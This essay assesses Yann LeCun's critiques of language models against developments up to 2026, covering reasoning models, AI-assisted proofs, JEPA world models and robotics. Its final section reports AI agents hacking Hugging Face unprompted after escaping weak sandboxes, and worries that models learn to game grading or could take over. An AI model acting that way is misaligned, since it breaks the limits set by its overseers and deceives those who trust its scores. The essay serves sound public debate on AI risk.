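LeCun's second argument goes back to his idea of reasoning as search. People take longer over hard problems, but a language model does the same amount of computation for every token, passing its input once through a fixed number of layers. The total depends only on the size of the network and the length of the answer. As LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast, a model does no more computation for a hard or even impossible question than for an easy one if the answers are equally long.

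This limits a model that must answer immediately. But a model can write out intermediate steps, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. In a model with 92 layers, one of the sizes LeCun mentioned, a one-token answer involves 92 layers of computation in sequence. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of working first, the sequence grows to about 92,000 layers. A model that learns to write more for harder problems can therefore use more computation on them.

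More computation counts as search only if the program also compares alternatives. A program can do this by having a language model generate many answers and a second network choose the best. Interviewed alongside Manyika, LeCun answered that such systems are no longer pure LLMs. That defends his claim about architecture, but it makes his argument much weaker as a forecast about products, since developers can add a search procedure to a language model.

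He also thought a system could search better by minimizing an energy function over abstract representations of answers, and only then turning the best one into words. Words can only be swapped for other words, but a representation made of continuous numbers can change gradually, so gradients can indicate how to improve it. In 2024 LeCun expected many systems to be able to plan their answers within a few years, but with a design "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs.

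### Text and a child's vision

The third argument is about data. In LeCun's Harvard slides, a language model trains on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person about 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumed that the 2 million fibres of the optic nerves carry 10 bytes per second each:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}.$$

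That is about 58 times as much as the text, a ratio LeCun rounded to 50. He concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and acting in the world, and that text alone cannot replace that experience.

The child's fiftyfold advantage is sensitive to the estimates behind it. In his later figures, from The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the text and the child each come to about 10¹⁴ bytes. The advantage disappeared because the estimate for text rose and the one for vision fell. With the same hours and number of fibres, the child's total is only that low if each fibre carries about one byte per second instead of ten.

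A more basic objection is that bytes do not measure knowledge. Fridman pointed out that language is already compressed, so a sentence can contain more useful information than a much larger video. LeCun agreed, but said that compression leaves less redundancy, which self-supervised learning needs because it predicts one part of the data from another. His redundancy argument is better than the byte count, but it also means the count alone proves little.

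The remaining disagreement is about whether text contains enough evidence of how the physical world works. Fridman thought a model could infer a good deal about gravity from jokes about falling cups. LeCun replied that most of what babies learn about objects never appears in text, because people don't need to tell each other what everyone knows. In a debate that The Decoder reported, Adam Brown answered LeCun with a comparison to evolution, arguing that a simple rule such as minimizing prediction error can produce complex abilities at a large enough scale. Brown's point undermines the idea that next-token prediction must be shallow, but it doesn't show that every physical skill can be learned from text. Neither side's argument rules out training the same kind of model on images and video as well.

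### The 2022 proposal

LeCun had already described his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper from 2022. It asks how machines can learn about the world largely by observation, how they can reason and plan in ways compatible with gradient-based learning, and how they can represent actions at several levels of detail. His answer was an architecture of six modules, all differentiable, so that gradients can pass through them:

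- A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
- A world model predicts how that state will change, in particular after an action.
- A cost module rates states, using built-in costs and a trainable critic that estimates future ones.
- A short-term memory stores past states and their costs.
- An actor looks for the best sequence of actions.
- A configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

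The design for the world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let x be what the system has observed and y what comes next. One network, the encoder, turns them into abstract representations s_x and s_y, and another, the predictor, estimates s_y from s_x. The energy is the prediction error between the two representations:

$$E(x, y, z) = D\big(s_y,\ \text{Pred}(s_x, z)\big).$$

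D measures the distance, and the latent variable z represents the information about y that x does not contain. As in 2015, the system finds z by minimizing the energy.

LeCun's example is a video of a street with trees on a windy day. A model that predicts pixels has to predict the movement of every leaf. The encoder in a JEPA can record that the leaves are moving and leave out the rest, so the predictor only has to deal with things like the path of a car. Because the encoder can leave out details, collapse is a danger again, so training has to keep the representations informative. Training also has to limit the information in z, or z could contain the answer.

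To plan, the system imagines a sequence of actions a₀, a₁ and so on, predicts the state after each one, and adds up the costs:

$$\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(s_t, a_t).$$

Suppose a robot has to move a bottle across a table. The direct route reaches the target exactly but knocks over a glass, for which the designers have set a penalty of 100. Another route avoids the glass but ends slightly off target, for a penalty of 1, so the robot chooses it. LeCun argued that such "guardrail" penalties could make a system safe by construction, but this works only if the designers thought of the danger and the world model predicts it. The Harvard slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems.

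LeCun kept search by minimization, latent variables and a separate memory from 2015, but dropped reconstruction of the input, the first term in predictive sparse decomposition. He told Fridman that his group had spent ten years trying to learn good representations of images and video by predicting pixels, and called the result "a complete failure". The same networks learned much better representations when researchers trained them with labels, so the training task seemed to be at fault. By 2024 he advised abandoning generative models, meaning models that predict the data itself, though he accepted that they worked for text, which people have already made abstract.

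By then, some evidence supported the world model. According to the Harvard slides, an image version of JEPA learned more useful features than a method that reconstructs hidden patches, and a video version did well at recognizing actions. The full architecture was still a plan. LeCun said that nobody knew how to train a system to plan at several levels, from booking a flight down to moving a muscle. In ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he compared the paper to saying "we need to build rockets" and giving the basic principles without the details.

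### The dispute with Gary Marcus

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a similar list of gaps in November 2012, two and a half years before LeCun's talk, although LeCun had been working on learning without labels since the early 2000s. Marcus wrote that deep learning lacked ways to represent causes and make logical inferences. He quotes the article in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018) and believes it was the first to say that deep learning alone would not be enough. In a Twitter argument in 2018, LeCun accused Marcus of hating deep learning, which Marcus denied. They disagreed about the remedy. Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with symbols and explicit rules that apply to any case, as in algebra, while LeCun proposed in his slides that year "replacing symbols by vectors and logic by algebra", so that gradient descent could train the whole system. Their positions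 were closer than the quarrel suggested, since Marcus thought memory networks were already doing something a little like what he had proposed.

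## How the arguments have fared, 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 LeCun told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he was leaving after 12 years. His new firm, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), develops world models and is based in Paris. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, and in early June it had roughly a dozen staff and no product. LeCun is its executive chairman, so he now has a financial interest in the claim that LLMs are a dead end.

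LeCun explained his break with Meta at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports him saying that Zuckerberg had backed the world-model project, but that Meta's AI organization turned in 2025 to catching up on language models. He also saw the main uses of world models in factories, power plants and drug manufacturing, where Meta has no customers.

### What LeCun grants and what he denies

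LeCun is as critical of the industry as ever. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he called the bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS". He does now credit the models with more ability than he once did. At RAISE he said that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code, but that they are "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video or readings from industrial sensors.

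He was more specific about what AI can and cannot do in Seoul on 12 October. According to *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026), he noted that AI can prove mathematical theorems, but said that language models lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world. Robots still struggle with chores that a 10-year-old can do without training. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he also said at the event that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

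That exception is a large one, because in 2024 LeCun had said that language models could reason and plan only in a very primitive way, if at all. It is also hard to reconcile with his own test of intelligence, which Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes as the ability "to solve new problems you've not been trained to solve". An open problem in mathematics is new by definition. LeCun could answer that developers train the models heavily on mathematics in general, but human mathematicians have had the same kind of training.

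### How models learn to revise their work

Reasoning models account for much of the change. These are language models that developers train to write out long working before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one way of doing this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program gives attempt i a reward r_i of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The attempt's score is

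$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less so. If one attempt in four succeeds, it scores 1.73 and the other three score −0.58.

The reward depends only on how the attempt ends. A model that makes a mistake and corrects it earns as much as one that never went wrong, so training can favour recovery. DeepSeek found that its model began to write longer working and re-examine earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of this behaviour. LeCun's formula for compounding errors leaves out recovery because it treats the first wrong token as final.

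LeCun compared learning to a cake in which this training is only the cherry, because a reward of 0 or 1 carries a single bit of information. He was right that one bit is very little, but it seems to be enough to teach a model that already knows a lot of mathematics to use that knowledge more carefully.

### Three results from autumn 2026

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. In November Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a stronger result (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician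 just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

The second result, from October, concerns search. In the logic problem 3-SAT, each of n variables is either true or false, and an assignment must satisfy conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every algorithm needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own algorithm, whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and wrote that an internal Claude model had found its core without human input.

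3-SAT is a pure case of what LeCun called reasoning as energy minimization. If the energy is the number of unsatisfied conditions, a solution is an assignment with zero energy. His 2015 scheme defined the answer but did not specify how to find it in a huge space. In this case, a language model produced a better search method.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams reports that a group of independent mathematicians announced the next day that several separate checking programs had accepted the proof.

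The length makes this a good test of the compounding-error argument. Under the argument's assumptions, a model would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting all 17 million lines right. No model is known to be nearly that reliable, but a model with a checker doesn't need to be. The argument has failed as a limit on what people can build with language models, though it still applies to long answers that nobody checks.

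Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, objects that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. That is a fair point about the Riemann proof, but it doesn't apply to the 3-SAT algorithm if Anthropic's account is right. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and that these proofs do not. Their objection concerns the purpose of mathematics, and an unreadable proof can still be correct.

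### Does this answer the demand of 2015 or confirm it?

Results from teams of agents working with a proof checker support part of LeCun's 2015 argument. These teams search among possible answers and reject bad ones, which is much of what he asked for. Like the old check reader, they combine a trained model with fixed rules for a valid result.

The autumn results are evidence against LeCun's view that the search should run over abstract representations instead of words. The language models behind these results propose their steps in words and symbols, using the autoregressive generation he considered a dead end. He can still say that such a system is no longer a pure LLM, but that is also true of the products sold by the industry he criticizes.

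LeCun's public reply after the Riemann proof was a joke that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*). Imperatrice sets the joke against a warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, that superintelligence was about to arrive. Andhrajyothy (2026), a Telugu news outlet, presents it as an answer to Elon Musk, who had said that superintelligence was already here. Either way, the joke moves the argument to the physical world, where LeCun's case has always been better, and does not dispute the proof.

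### Robots and perception

At RAISE, LeCun gave two examples of what is missing: domestic robots and "level-five" self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere without human help. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities, but only within limited areas, so his claim about level-five cars holds even if his joke is an exaggeration.

Tests from November 2026 suggest that "completely useless" is too strong. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A model that had learned nothing about how bodies and objects move could hardly have done that. But it failed in the other 39, and a simulator is more predictable than a real kitchen.

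When Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5* the same month, it reported that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept on a narrow job, and one failure in 25 is a lot for a production line. It also doesn't meet LeCun's standard, which is that the robot do a chore it has never trained for. His comparison with a 10-year-old is a little unfair, though, because the child has had ten years of practice at handling objects.

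Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested perception in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. This fits LeCun's view that perception lags when models learn from text. But the 73% doesn't show how often models fail visual questions, and the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, which may have favoured visual ones.

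### V-JEPA 2 and planning with a world model

LeCun's alternative has also produced results. Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, published *V-JEPA 2* in June 2025. They trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the representations of parts they had hidden. They then froze this encoder and trained a second network, on about 62 hours of video from robot arms, to predict how the representation changes after an action.

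To plan, the system receives a picture of the goal and looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to it:

$$\min_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \big\| \hat{s}_T(a_1, \dots, a_T) - s_{\text{goal}} \big\|_1.$$

Here s_goal is the representation of the goal picture and ŝ_T is the predicted representation after T actions. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, robot arms picked up objects and put them down elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. This is the 2022 proposal working on a small scale, with very little robot data.

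For these tasks, however, people had to supply pictures of intermediate goals, such as the gripper holding the cup. 김 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* that AMI Labs researcher Quentin Garrido described a way around this in Seoul. One world model chooses the intermediate goals and another works out the movements that reach each of them. A robot arm using this method moved objects successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 0% when it planned the whole task at once. LeCun had said in 2024 that nobody knew how to train a system to plan at several levels, and this result is a modest start, with two levels and one simple task.

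Garrido's talk also addressed a weakness that world models share with language models. Each prediction starts from the last predicted state, so errors can accumulate as a task gets longer. LeCun objects to the same structure in autoregressive generation. Observing the world again after each action corrects some of the error, much as a proof checker does in mathematics, but it can't correct a plan before the robot starts to move. Planning in larger steps reduces the number of predictions.

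Garrido also suggested combining world models with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into a movement. The action model would propose movements, and the world model would predict the consequences of each and choose one. If that works, the two approaches may become parts of one system.

### A small text model and a very large one

On 29 October 2026, Randall Balestriero and LeCun published *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026), which some readers took as proof that LeCun had been right. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, presented it as showing that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. That claim is broader than what the paper measured.

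They took 1,024 images with captions and compared a text model with an image model that had trained separately. For each image i, let A_i be the ten other images that the image model places closest to it, and B_i the ten images whose captions the text model places closest to its caption. The score is the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{1024} \sum_{i=1}^{1024} \frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{10}.$$

The JEPA text model, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184, and Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with about 72 billion, scored 0.154. A chance score would be about 0.01. On average, about 1.8 neighbours out of ten matched for the JEPA and 1.5 for Qwen. The difference is small in absolute terms, but the JEPA was trained on 116 billion tokens and the larger language models on 15 to 18 trillion.

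The small model learned from pairs of texts about the same image. One term in the training loss pulled the representations of the two texts together, while a second kept representations spread out so that they didn't collapse. A next-token predictor of the same size, trained on the same texts, scored only 0.111. This comparison is the paper's most informative because it changes the training method and keeps the texts fixed.

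Balestriero and LeCun also show that next-token prediction has the same two parts. If h(c) represents the context c and w_y the next token y, its loss is

$$-\,h(c) \cdot w_y + \log \sum_v e^{h(c) \cdot w_v}.$$

The first term pulls the context toward the token that follows it, and the second prevents collapse. On this analysis, a language model is a kind of JEPA with poorly chosen pairs, because both halves of a pair come from the same document and share its wording as well as its subject. That would explain why LLMs need so much data to agree with image models. The analysis also makes the two designs look more similar than LeCun suggests in his speeches.

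However, an image-captioning program wrote two of the three texts for each image, so the text model indirectly received information from the images. In a smaller experiment without the captioning program, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that their comparisons with the big language models depend on these captions.

The paper doesn't test reasoning, planning or the prediction of physical events. Its central theorem gives conditions under which separately trained JEPAs learn the same representation up to a rotation, but the theorem doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, the kind AMI Labs needs for its world models.

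### From missing abilities to AI risk

LeCun now uses the limits of current systems to argue that AI is not dangerous, a subject that the abstract and slides of his 2015 talk do not discuss. 박 reports that in Seoul, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He added that progress comes gradually and in many separate fields, so no all-powerful AI will suddenly appear.

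LeCun gave a different argument to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. He considered such incidents entirely preventable.

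Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, disagrees. He said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the same audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

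Part of this dispute does depend on missing abilities, since a takeover within three years is less likely if current systems cannot plan well in the real world. But LeCun's strongest evidence comes from household chores and driving, and an agent can break into a computer without physical skills. Software is one of the two fields he exempts from his criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI. The missing abilities would also be less reassuring if AMI Labs succeeded, because it is trying to add planning and an understanding of cause and effect.

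The rest of the dispute is about training and containment, and the missing abilities do little to resolve it. LeCun and Christiano could agree that the agents in July pursued the goal they had. Christiano worries that training may give a system a goal its developers didn't intend. A more secure sandbox limits the damage without correcting the goal. LeCun's answer relies on good engineering, yet in the same interview he said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right about that, "preventable" incidents may keep happening.
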